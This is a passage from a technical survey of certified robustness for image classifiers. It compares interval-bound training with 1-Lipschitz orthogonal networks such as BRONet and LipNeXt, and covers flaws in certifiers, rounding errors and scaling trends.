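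| Dataset and ε | Standard: clean | EDAC: clean / attacked | IBP: clean / certified | Newer method: clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50 | 99.58 / 98.95 | 98.87 / 98.26 | 99.16 / 98.52 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50 | 99.51 / 95.02 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 98.56 / 93.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | 89.18 / 72.42 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 78.82 / 64.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | 78.95 / 42.48 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 54.28 / 35.41 |
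| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96 | 46.79 / 33.16 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 35.97 / 27.73 |

On MNIST at ε = 0.1, certified training lowers clean accuracy by about a third of a percentage point. On CIFAR-10, it lowers clean accuracy by 12 points at the smaller radius and 37 at the larger one.

The newer methods retain a clear advantage at small radii on photographs. At large radii, most of their advantage in certified accuracy came from comparisons with weak baselines. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, IBP left 8.15% more images uncertified than the best newer method according to published results, but only 2.48% more after fair tuning. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP and MTL-IBP differ by only 0.13 points in certified accuracy, though MTL-IBP has higher clean accuracy.

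### Treating accuracy and certification as two objectives

CTBENCH reports one configuration per method, but each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. A comparison of single configurations may therefore reflect the trade-off each researcher chose. Kaulen and colleagues instead looked for each method's Pareto front, the configurations for which neither accuracy can improve without lowering the other. They tuned IBP, CROWN-IBP (which adds CROWN bounds at the output), SABR and MTL-IBP with 300 automated trials each per benchmark. Fast verifiers guided the search, and α,β-CROWN then checked the most promising networks.

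Several rankings changed:

- **CIFAR-10 at 2/255.** In CTBENCH, MTL-IBP beat SABR on both measures. After the new search, SABR was better for high clean accuracy, with one network reaching 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified. MTL-IBP had the highest certified accuracy, but only by a small margin.
- **TinyImageNet.** SABR had trailed MTL-IBP by almost seven points in certified accuracy. One of its new configurations reached 40.61% clean and 28.86% certified, compared with 39.75% and 30.67% for MTL-IBP. The choice between them now depends on which accuracy matters more.
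- **CIFAR-10 at 8/255.** All four methods contributed to the combined front, and the differences were modest. IBP reached 50.98% clean and 35.35% certified, which narrowed MTL-IBP's lead in clean accuracy.

CROWN-IBP also improved at 2/255, with clean accuracy rising from 67.60% in CTBENCH to 76.33% and certified accuracy from 57.11% to 60.94%. One reason was the gradual shift from clean to worst-case loss during training, a step that later work had dropped as unnecessary.

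Differences below about half a point mean little, since retraining with another random seed can change results by that much. The absolute numbers also overstate performance, because Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test images, as is common practice. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with separate validation images, the results were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255.

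### Where the gap comes from

Training for robustness lowers clean accuracy even when the robustness isn't certified. On CIFAR-10, EDAC loses about 2 points of clean accuracy relative to standard training at ε = 2/255 and 12 points at 8/255. At the larger radius, attacks still defeat it on more than half of all images. Certified training with MTL-IBP loses a further 10 points of clean accuracy at the smaller radius and 25 at the larger one. These figures suggest that making networks certifiable causes most of the clean-accuracy loss at both radii, but the split is approximate because each method could trade some clean accuracy for robustness or the reverse.

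Loose bounds in the final verification explain little of this at large radii. Attacks on the MTL-IBP network at 8/255 leave 36.02% of images correctly classified, so a perfect verifier could add at most 0.61 points to the certified 35.41%. At 2/255 it could add up to 3.28 points. Loose bounds do more harm during training, when they force the weights into a form that intervals can handle. In CTBENCH, the networks with the best certified accuracy at small radii were consistently those with the lowest propagation tightness. There was no such clear pattern at large radii, where tighter training bounds haven't yet produced better networks.

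The resulting networks also behave as if they had too little capacity. Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers using IBP on CIFAR-10, and certified accuracy peaked at 7 layers even on the training images, so poor generalization can't explain the decline in deeper networks. Extra width helped, but doubling it raised SABR's certified accuracy at 2/255 only from 62.84% to 63.28%. The networks have enough parameters, but interval training prevents them from using those parameters freely. This is probably not a strict limit on what certifiable networks can represent, since any continuous function can be approximated as closely as desired by a network that IBP can certify.

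It is less clear how much of the remaining gap comes from the robustness requirement itself. Six certified MNIST networks in CTBENCH, each trained with a different method at ε = 0.3, all failed to certify the same 452 of 10,000 test images. If their failures had been independent, we would expect almost no images to defeat all six. Some images may be hard for any robust classifier, but all six methods rely on interval bounds, so they may share a weakness that another design would avoid.

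## 1-Lipschitz and orthogonal-layer image classifiers

Networks with a known Lipschitz constant can be certified without interval bounds. If the constant is 1, the certified radius is the margin divided by √2. It is hard to build a network that keeps its constant at 1 and still classifies images well.

### Why the product of layer norms is loose

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix W, which is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. The product of these norms is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, but it is usually far too large because different layers lengthen different directions.

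Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a norm of 2, so multiplying the norms gives a bound of 4 for the pair. But the pair returns every vector unchanged, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1. For ten such pairs, the bound is about a million, which makes every certified radius about a million times too small.

An orthogonal matrix W satisfies WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix. The squared length of Wx is therefore xᵀWᵀWx = xᵀx, the squared length of x. Since W doesn't stretch or shrink any vector, there is no stretching for later layers to cancel, and the product bound for a stack of orthogonal layers is exact.

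Brau and colleagues illustrate the difference with one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network classified it with a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 was enough to eliminate that margin. A 1-Lipschitz network's margin was only about 0.34, yet it certified that no perturbation smaller than 0.24 would change the classification.

### Three ways to enforce the constraint

**A penalty** adds a multiple of ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the training loss. With the right step size, each gradient step on the penalty alone changes each of the matrix's stretching factors s to s(3 − s²)/2. A factor of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999. But the classification loss also changes the weights, so they end up only close to orthogonal, and a certificate still requires a computed upper bound on each matrix's norm.

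**A parameterization** lets the optimizer adjust an unconstrained matrix θ and uses a fixed formula to turn θ into valid weights. Several formulas start from A = θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that flipping it across its diagonal reverses the sign of every entry.

| Method | Weights used in the layer | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley transform | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | Orthogonal |
| Matrix exponential | I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … | Orthogonal if the series is complete |
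| AOL (almost-orthogonal layer) | θD^(−1/2), where D is diagonal and holds the row sums of \|θᵀθ\| | Norm at most 1 |
| BRO (block reflector orthogonal layer) | I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, where V is an unconstrained matrix with fewer columns than rows | Orthogonal |

For a 2×2 example, let θ have rows (3, 0.7) and (0.2, −1). Then A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), and the Cayley transform gives

W = [0.6, −0.8; 0.8, 0.6],

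with the semicolon separating the rows. This is a rotation by 53 degrees. It sends (1, 2) to (−1, 2), and both vectors have length √5. The diagonal entries of θ had no effect, and any other θ would also have produced a rotation.

The matrix exponential of the same A is a rotation by 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, in the other direction. Stopping the series after A²/2 gives a matrix that lengthens every vector by 0.8%. Over 32 such layers, the difference between two inputs could grow by 28%, and certificates computed with a Lipschitz constant of 1 would be too large.

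Lai, Huang and colleagues designed the BRO layer to avoid such approximations (*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, 2025). They report that another method, which computes a matrix square root iteratively, lost orthogonality when training started from ordinary random weights, even in 64-bit arithmetic. BRO reverses the directions spanned by the columns of a matrix V and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged. With the single column V = (1, −2), the layer is a reflection with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Using few columns saves time and memory, but a single BRO layer can't represent every orthogonal matrix.

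Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image, and making the matrix at each kernel position orthogonal doesn't make the whole operation orthogonal. BRO and the Cayley method therefore apply a Fourier transform, which turns the convolution into a separate matrix multiplication for each spatial frequency. They then make each of those matrices orthogonal, which requires arithmetic with complex numbers.

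Newer software constructs orthogonal kernels directly. With the library that Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) describe in *Orthogonium*, training on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, takes at most 1.13 times as long as with ordinary convolutions. The constraint therefore adds little time to each training step, although Boissin and colleagues note that certifiable training typically needs more steps.

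**Manifold optimization** starts with orthogonal weight matrices and keeps them orthogonal throughout training. Orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, and an ordinary gradient step would leave it, so the optimizer converts the gradient into a small skew-symmetric matrix Δ and replaces the weight matrix W with W·exp(Δ). The product stays orthogonal because exp(Δ) is orthogonal. The network itself contains only plain matrix multiplications. Brau and colleagues know of no version of this method that works directly on convolution kernels.

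### Activations that preserve length

ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, but it can reduce that distance to zero. For example, it maps both −1 and −3 to 0. In a stack of orthogonal layers with ReLUs, differences between images therefore shrink with depth, and so do the margins. The Lipschitz bound of 1 still holds, but the network may be unable to come close to it.

Designers instead use activations that rearrange or reflect values. MaxMin takes two values and outputs the larger one first, so (1, 3) becomes (3, 1). The absolute value also works, since it only flips the sign of negative numbers. Both can map different inputs to the same output, but they preserve the length of small input changes except where MaxMin's two values are equal or the absolute value's input is zero.

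Other standard components need replacing. Batch normalization can amplify differences because it divides by a measure of spread, so 1-Lipschitz networks only subtract the mean. A residual connection adds a layer's input x to its output f(x), which can double a difference. Boissin and colleagues' library offers a weighted average instead, αx + (1 − α)f(x), which doesn't amplify differences.

### Training for margins

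A 1-Lipschitz network can still have tiny margins, in which case its certificates are correct but cover radii too small to be useful. Certifying a radius of 36/255, a common choice, requires a margin of √2 · 36/255, or about 0.2. One common loss subtracts this amount from the correct label's score before computing cross-entropy. A correct label that leads by only 0.1 then trails by 0.1, so training continues to increase the margin. A related method, GloRo, adds an artificial "not certified" class whose score is the runner-up's plus the required margin.

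Lai and colleagues argue that a 1-Lipschitz network can't give every image a large margin. They prove a lower bound on the margin loss, which rises as the network's capacity to fit arbitrary labels falls, and a small Lipschitz constant limits that capacity. Their logit annealing loss therefore multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability assigned to the correct label after the subtraction and β is a constant. The loss shrinks for images that already have a large enough margin, which leaves more capacity for the others.

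On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the new loss raised the median certified radius from 0.258 to 0.284. Lai and colleagues also used the loss to train BRONet, the network they built from BRO layers, and it accounts for more than half of BRONet's improvement over its predecessor on ImageNet. Certified accuracy there at a radius of 36/255 rose from 35.3% to 36.6% with the new loss, then to 37.1% with a change to the architecture, and then to 37.6% with BRO layers.

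### How LipNeXt works

The largest network of this kind is LipNeXt (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which has up to two billion parameters, while most earlier systems had 32 million or fewer. It omits attention, which has no simple Lipschitz bound. It also omits convolutions, so that manifold optimization can train all its large matrices.

Matrix exponentials normally take a lot of computation. Hu and colleagues observed that large networks train with small learning rates, so each Δ is small and a few terms of the series are enough. In the 2×2 case, stopping after Δ²/2 lengthens vectors by a factor of about 1 + a⁴/8, where a is the rotation angle. The error is the 0.8% from before when a = 0.5, but only about one part in a billion when a = 0.01. The optimizer adds terms when Δ is larger and uses the full exponential for the largest updates. An approximated update takes at most five extra matrix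 multiplications. Once per pass through the training data, the optimizer also replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one, which removes accumulated error.

Orthogonal matrices mix the channels, which are the numbers the network stores at each position in the image, but another operation has to move information between positions. Many modern image networks use depthwise convolutions for this, which filter each channel separately. Hu and colleagues prove that a depthwise convolution preserves length only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. A convolution with such a kernel can only shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign.

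A kernel with two entries, a and b, shows why. Applied to an image with one bright pixel, it produces the values a and b, so preserving length requires a² + b² = 1. Applied to two adjacent bright pixels, it produces a, a + b and b. The input has squared length 2, and the output has squared length 2(a² + b²) + 2ab = 2 + 2ab. These are equal only if ab = 0, so one entry must be zero. Larger kernels fail in the same way when the two bright pixels are placed so that only the kernel's first and last nonzero entries overlap.

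The theorem assumes that the image wraps around at its edges. It also requires the image to be wide enough that the kernel doesn't overlap itself around the edge, a condition Hu and colleagues leave out. On an image three pixels wide, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) preserves length though it is not a shift. The omission doesn't affect LipNeXt's certificates, because shifts preserve length on images of any size.

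LipNeXt therefore uses shifts directly. Each block

1. adds a learned value for each position, so that the network can tell positions apart,
2. multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix R,
3. shifts one sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of four directions,
4. multiplies by Rᵀ and then by another orthogonal matrix M, and
5. adds a bias and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

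Every step has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The shifts have no trainable weights, but without them clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting all the channels gave 79.0%, perhaps because the network then lost information about where features had been.

LipNeXt also trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that is fast on current chips. On eight H100 processors, a one-billion-parameter version took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, compared with 10.5 minutes for the 86-million-parameter BRONet.

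### Current results

The table shows accuracy in percent. "Generated" means that the training data included extra images from a diffusion model.

| Dataset | Network and parameters | Generated | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at a larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 68 million | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 (at 108/255) |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 (at 108/255) |
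| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt, 512 million | Yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 28.3 (at 108/255) |
| ImageNet | BRONet, 86 million | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 21.6 (at 108/255) |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2 billion | No | 57.0 | 41.2 | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2 billion, trained for radius 1 | No | 41.0 | – | 22.4 (at 1) |

LipNeXt's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about seven points below that of the best unconstrained classifiers, which exceed 99%. On ImageNet, LipNeXt reaches 57.0%, while unconstrained networks trained on the same photographs reach about 85% and models pretrained on larger collections have exceeded 90% since 2021. LipNeXt's advantage over BRONet on ImageNet is mostly in clean accuracy. When trained with generated images, BRONet comes within half a point of LipNeXt's certified accuracy with about 1/23 as many parameters.

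The certified perturbations are small. Image files store each pixel's color values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A radius of 36/255 allows one value to change by 36 levels, or 1,296 values by one level each. Those 1,296 values make up 42% of a CIFAR-10 image but less than 1% of an ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 × 224 pixels. A radius of 1 allows one value to go from 0 to 255, or 43% of the values in such a photograph to change by one level each.

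By comparison, the ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 from certified training allows every value to change by eight levels. On CIFAR-10, changing every value by that much gives an ℓ2 distance about 12 times as large as 36/255. High certified accuracy at 36/255 is therefore not evidence that 1-Lipschitz networks have overcome the losses seen in interval training.

### Why the gap is larger on ImageNet

Larger perturbations don't explain the gap at 36/255, because a perturbation of that radius, spread evenly over the image, changes each value one-seventh as much on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. A radius of 1 on ImageNet changes each value about as much as 36/255 does on CIFAR-10, and the certified accuracies at those radii are 22.4% and 81.7%, respectively.

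The number of classes seems to matter a great deal. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have images of the same size and equally large training sets, yet LipNeXt's clean accuracy falls from 92.7% on CIFAR-10 to 63.6% on CIFAR-100, while the best unconstrained networks lose only a few points. Part of LipNeXt's drop may come from CIFAR-100 having a tenth as many real training images per class. On 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, a LipNeXt model with one billion parameters, trained for radius 1, reached 51.7% clean and 30.0% certified accuracy. With all 1,000 classes, the same design reached 40.2% and 21.1%.

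A likely reason is that every correct prediction needs a margin over the closest competing class, and ImageNet has many similar classes, including more than 100 dog breeds. An ordinary network can amplify a faint difference in fur or ear shape into a large difference in scores, but a 1-Lipschitz network can change its scores by no more than the difference in the pixels. Training for a larger radius makes this problem worse. LipNeXt's clean accuracy on ImageNet is 16 points lower when it is trained for radius 1 instead of 36/255.

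Lai and colleagues' capacity argument supports the same conclusion, since the network has to fit many more images and classes under the same limit on its slopes, but it doesn't predict how large the gap should be. LipNeXt's accuracy on ImageNet was still rising at the largest size tested, which suggests that the current gap is not fixed. The lack of generated data probably explains little of the gap, because adding such data raised BRONet's clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet by only about three points each.

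### Errors in the certifiers

A Lipschitz certificate is only as reliable as the code that computes it. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three exploitable flaws in the published certifier for GloRo:

- **Wrong constants for small weights.** They took an ordinary, non-robust MNIST network, repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last. These changes cancel, so the network's behavior and its true constant stay essentially the same. But the certifier computed tiny constants and reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the test images it had certified.
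- **Certificates for ties.** The certifier approved any prediction in which all the scores were equal, at every radius. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that makes every score zero.
- **Rounding to zero.** With extremely small weights, rounding produced a Lipschitz constant of 0, which implies that no perturbation can change the output.

Tobler and colleagues also found a problem in GloRo's design. It estimates spectral norms by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a Lipschitz constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. Their replacement uses Gram iteration, which approaches the true value from above, and exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. They proved its code correct with the program verifier Dafny.

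Building the constraint into the architecture doesn't prevent such mistakes. Tests of the Orthogonium library showed that a published "1-Lipschitz" activation lacked a factor of 1/√2, so its real constant was √2. A network with ten such activations would have a guaranteed constant of 32 instead of 1.

### Low-precision arithmetic

Even a correct certifier usually proves its result for exact real numbers, but deployed networks round after almost every operation. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that this rounding can invalidate certificates from the Dafny-verified program. In 32-bit arithmetic, the false certificates found for normally trained networks were at radii of about 10⁻⁶ or less. A search at the standard radii found no false certificates for ordinary test images.

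An attacker who controls the weights can use rounding errors to make some of a network's robustness certificates false. Murray added a million to every unit in a network's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the next layer. These changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic and leave the Lipschitz constant the same, but they cause large rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. The altered MNIST network kept 98.33% accuracy, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates at radius 0.3 were false, as were at least 370 certificates (7.9%) for a CIFAR-10 network altered in the same way. A buyer or regulator who receives both a model and its certificate from the developer would therefore need to check the arithmetic too.

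Murray's own certifier subtracts a proven bound on rounding error from each margin. In 32-bit arithmetic, this lowered the share of test images certified by at most about six percentage points on five of six networks. On the sixth, the CIFAR-10 network, the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%, though extra measurements in 64-bit arithmetic raised it to 33.0%. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method certified no images on any network.

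Rounding error could be a problem for LipNeXt, which trains in 16-bit bfloat16. Murray's certifier rejects any layer whose width, multiplied by the largest relative rounding error of one operation, is 1 or more, because the worst-case error in a sum can then be as large as the sum itself. For LipNeXt's widest layers, with 5,792 channels, the product would be about 23 in bfloat16. Running the finished network in 32-bit arithmetic would bring the product far below 1, but the trained matrices would still have to be orthogonal to high precision. If each of the three matrix multiplications in every one of the 32 blocks lengthened vectors by 0.1%, the network's Lipschitz constant could reach 1.10.

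Rounding errors are usually much smaller than the worst case, partly because many chips multiply 16-bit numbers but add the results in 32 bits. Murray leaves a sound certificate for such hardware to future work.

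## How certified accuracy has risen since 2018, and what more data and compute buy

For about seven years, researchers have tested interval-trained and 1-Lipschitz networks on the same photographs at the same radii. The results form two series, one for ℓ∞ perturbations and one for ℓ2.

### Interval training under ℓ∞ perturbations

The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent. The 2018 row gives the exact solver's results for the original IBP network. Mao and colleagues collected the published figures for 2020 to 2024 in CTBENCH, and the last row is their own retuned result.

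| Year | Method | Certified at 2/255 | Certified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | IBP | 50.0 | 32.0 |
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP | 54.0 | 33.4 |
| 2021 | IBP with better initialization | 52.9 | 35.0 |
| 2022 | SABR | 62.8 | 35.1 |
| 2023 | TAPS or its variant STAPS | 63.0 | 35.1 |
| 2024 | MTL-IBP | 63.2 | 35.4 |
| 2025 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 64.4 | 35.4 |

At 2/255, most of the rise came in a single step, when SABR began mixing attacks with intervals. Every method since 2021 has used the same seven-layer network and no extra images, so the gain must come from the training loss and from tuning. SABR's lead over the 2021 version of IBP shrank from the published 10.0 points to 7.6 when Mao and colleagues tuned both. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, certified accuracy also rose, from 17.9% in 2021 to 27.7% in 2025, and further tuning by Kaulen and colleagues raised it to 30.7%.

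At 8/255, certified accuracy has barely moved since 2021, although the newer losses raised clean accuracy.

This stall is specific to interval training. In an ℓ∞-dist Net, each unit outputs the largest gap between its inputs and its weights. If no input changes by more than 0.1, the output can't change by more than 0.1, so the network is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞. SortNet, a 2022 generalization, reached 40.4% certified and 54.8% clean accuracy at 8/255. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) then raised its certified accuracy to 41.8% with generated training images in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*. Interval-based methods therefore don't outperform all others at this radius, although Mao and colleagues left networks like SortNet out of CTBENCH on the grounds that they do.

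### Lipschitz networks under ℓ2 perturbations

The second table shows clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255. The 2019 figures come from a comparison in *LIPSHIFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025), and the rest come from Lai and colleagues and Hu and colleagues. BCOP and SOC are early orthogonal convolutions, and LiResNet is the network that BRONet improved on.

| Year | Network | Parameters | Original images: clean / certified | With generated images: clean / certified |
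|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | BCOP | 2 million | 75.1 / 58.3 | – |
| 2021 | SOC | 27 million | 76.3 / 62.6 | – |
| 2022 | SOC, improved | 40 million | 79.1 / 66.5 | – |
| 2023 | LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0 / 69.8 | 87.0 / 78.1 |
| 2025 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 / 70.6 | 87.2 / 78.3 |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 / 73.2 | 88.2 / 79.2 |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 512 million | – | 92.7 / 81.7 |

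This series has no comparable stall, but its ImageNet results start later. In May 2023, Altstidl and colleagues left ImageNet out of their experiments because they considered deterministic guarantees on it marginal. LiResNet reached 35.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet that year, followed by BRONet with 37.6% in 2025 and LipNeXt with 41.2% in 2026, all without generated images.

### Which changes produced the ℓ2 gains

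The choice of layer now matters little, although much of this literature is about new kinds of layer. Lai and colleagues put seven kinds into the same basic architecture, with the same loss and the same generated images, and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. The Cayley layer, published in 2021, reached 77.7%, compared with 61.4% in its original network.

Generated images probably account for about half of that 16-point difference, since they added 7.7 points to BRONet and 8.3 to LiResNet. The rest comes from a better architecture, better losses and three times as many parameters. Recent changes to the loss have had small effects at this radius. Logit annealing added nothing on CIFAR-10 to a LiResNet already trained with generated images, and added one point on ImageNet.

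LipNeXt's main contribution is making large networks practical. At about the same size as BRONet, and without generated images, it certifies 71.2% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with BRONet's 70.6%. Quadrupling LipNeXt's parameters raised its certified accuracy to 73.2%. Hu and colleagues found that further increases in size raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, which they attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. With generated images, the 512-million-parameter version improved on both measures.

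### Width and depth

Hu and colleagues also ran the most informative test of model size, training LipNeXt on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and certifying it at radius 1. With depth fixed at 32 blocks, they varied the width:

| Width | Approximate parameters | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 1,456 | 128 million | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
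| 2,896 | 512 million | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% |

Each doubling of the parameters added 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of slowing. Adding depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, going from 32 to 64 blocks raised certified accuracy from 26.2% to 26.9%, and going to 128 blocks gave 26.8%. The 128-block figure is uncertain, because a separate comparison of one-billion-parameter networks lists the same configuration at 28.9%. If the higher figure is right, depth was still helping at 128 blocks.

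On the full set of 1,000 classes, the gain was smaller. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 points at 36/255, and doubled the time per training pass. If each further doubling added 0.9 points, ten more points at 36/255 would take about 11 doublings, or a network with more than four trillion parameters.

### More real images

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, measured the effects of data and compute separately. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes, making proportionally more passes over the smaller ones. Doubling the data added about five points of certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. Training longer on the same images also helped, but with diminishing returns.

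They also tested whether the networks lacked capacity. A 1-Lipschitz network could fit the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly, with certificates at radius 1, but did much worse on test images. In another experiment, a single architecture reached either 93.2% clean accuracy with no certified accuracy or 76.8% clean with 61.7% certified, depending on one constant in the loss. So data, rather than capacity, is the limit on CIFAR-10. This is compatible with the capacity argument by Lai and colleagues, which applies more strongly to large datasets such as ImageNet.

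Prach and Lampert construct an extreme case in which robustness needs more data than accuracy. Each input has many coordinates equal to 1 or −1, and a random rule assigns a label to every combination of them. A final coordinate also contains the correct label, but as a tiny number. An ordinary classifier can read the label from that coordinate, but a small perturbation can set it to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the random rule. With 22 large coordinates, there are about 4.2 million combinations, and 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2% of them. On the rest, a robust classifier learned from those examples can do no better than chance, even though a perfect robust classifier exists.

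CIFAR-10 resembles this case to some degree. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 components, ordered from most to least variation across the images. With only the first 16, a standard network reached 43% accuracy on test images, and a 1-Lipschitz network reached 31% certified accuracy. They then added components 513 to 3,072, which contain 2% of the variation. The standard network's accuracy rose to 86%, but the 1-Lipschitz network's certified accuracy rose only to 35%. Most of the standard network's gain came from features too faint for a robust classifier to use.

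### Generated images

Collecting more CIFAR-10 photographs is difficult, so researchers generate extra training images instead. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues showed in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) that training on generated images improves uncertified robustness, even when the generator has seen only the original training set. They found that random, unrealistic images also helped.

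Altstidl and colleagues applied the idea to four certified designs, two for ℓ∞ and two for ℓ2. They generated 1, 5 or 10 million images with a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10, and used 70% generated and 30% real images in each training pass. Certified accuracy rose for all four designs, by up to 5.3 percentage points. But using more than 1 million generated images barely helped the largest version of LOT, one of the ℓ2 networks. Its certified accuracy was 68.9% with 1 million, 69.1% with 5 million and 69.0% with 10 million.

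Longer training helped more consistently, but only when the training data included generated images. Tripling the number of passes raised the same network's certified accuracy from 67.5% to 69.1% with 5 million generated images, but left it almost unchanged without them (64.5% to 64.4%).

Generated images probably help by preventing overfitting. The networks with the largest gap between training and test accuracy gained most. When Altstidl and colleagues trained SortNet on real images alone, removing dropout, a standard guard against overfitting, lowered its certified accuracy from 39.7% to 37.4%. With generated images, SortNet did better without dropout. Once the gap has closed, more generated images bring little further improvement.

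*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) proposes another reason: generated images are easier to classify on average. Mixing them with real images lowers the share of hard examples, so training can focus on building large margins for the rest. Training on generated images alone made results worse, which suggests that the hard examples are still needed.

Generated images raise accuracy much less than real ones. Lai and colleagues added 4 million generated images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, which is more than six doublings. At five points per doubling, BRONet would have gone from 70.6% to over 100%, so the rule can't extend that far. BRONet reached 78.3%. Some of these gains may also depend on outside data. Prach and Lampert note that LiResNet's record of 78.1% relied on generated images filtered by a model that had trained on 940 million images.

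### A scaling law for uncertified robustness

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted a formula to the results of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images from seven generators of varying quality. For N parameters and D images, the formula predicts

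loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where B and E depend on image quality. More parameters shrink the first term and more images the second, but neither reduces E.

A network trained with efficient settings chosen using the formula withstood a standard set of attacks on 74% of test images, a record at the time. Training took 300 million generated images and over 10²¹ operations. The formula also predicts that robustness levels off near 90%, and that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

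The plateau occurs because some attacks change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. For the same reason, people in a small study also classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly. A perfect score at this radius, including in certified accuracy, would therefore require a network to keep some labels that people would reject.

The 10³⁰ figure is much less certain, since it comes from extrapolating to a billion times the compute of the record run and assuming that methods don't improve. It also doesn't apply directly to certified training, which has a different loss and usually a different architecture. Among these studies, the best certified result at this radius is SortNet's 41.8%, which is 32 points below the uncertified record.

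### From trend to forecast

Certified accuracy in the ℓ2 results rose from 58.3% in 2019 to 81.7% in 2026. Extending that rise in a straight line to 100% around 2032 is unreliable, because certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, which is 92.7% for the best of these networks. Part of the rise also came from introducing generated images, which can only be done once. Without them, the increase was about two points a year instead of three.

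The trend also depends on the radius. Scaling LipNeXt from 256 to 512 million parameters, with generated images, added 4.5 points of clean accuracy and 2.5 points of certified accuracy at 36/255, but less than one point at 72/255 or 108/255. Among networks trained only on the original images, the best result at 108/255 is still 49.0%, from an AOL network published in 2022. LipNeXt's best is 45.9%, though its clean accuracy is ten points higher. Certified accuracy at 36/255, the radius the field keeps reporting, can therefore approach the top of the benchmark while certified accuracy at larger radii improves slowly.

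More hopefully, certified training has used very little compute. Altstidl and colleagues ran each experiment on a single processor. A pass through ImageNet with the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt takes the equivalent of 17.8 minutes on eight H100 processors, so 500 passes would take about six days. At the chips' peak speed, that is about 4 × 10²¹ operations. Llama 7B, a small language model from 2023, took about ten times as many, by the rule of thumb that Bartoldson and colleagues use. No one has yet tried certified training at the scale of a frontier model, but the measured gain of about one point per doubling on ImageNet suggests that a larger budget would also need better methods.

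Frontier AI systems are also improving. Certified accuracy on ImageNet rose by about two points a year between 2023 and 2026, but frontier developers have moved on from image classification to language and agent tasks. Neither the ℓ∞ nor the ℓ2 series includes such tasks, so neither shows how fast certified networks might catch up on them.

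## What certifiable networks can represent, and at what size

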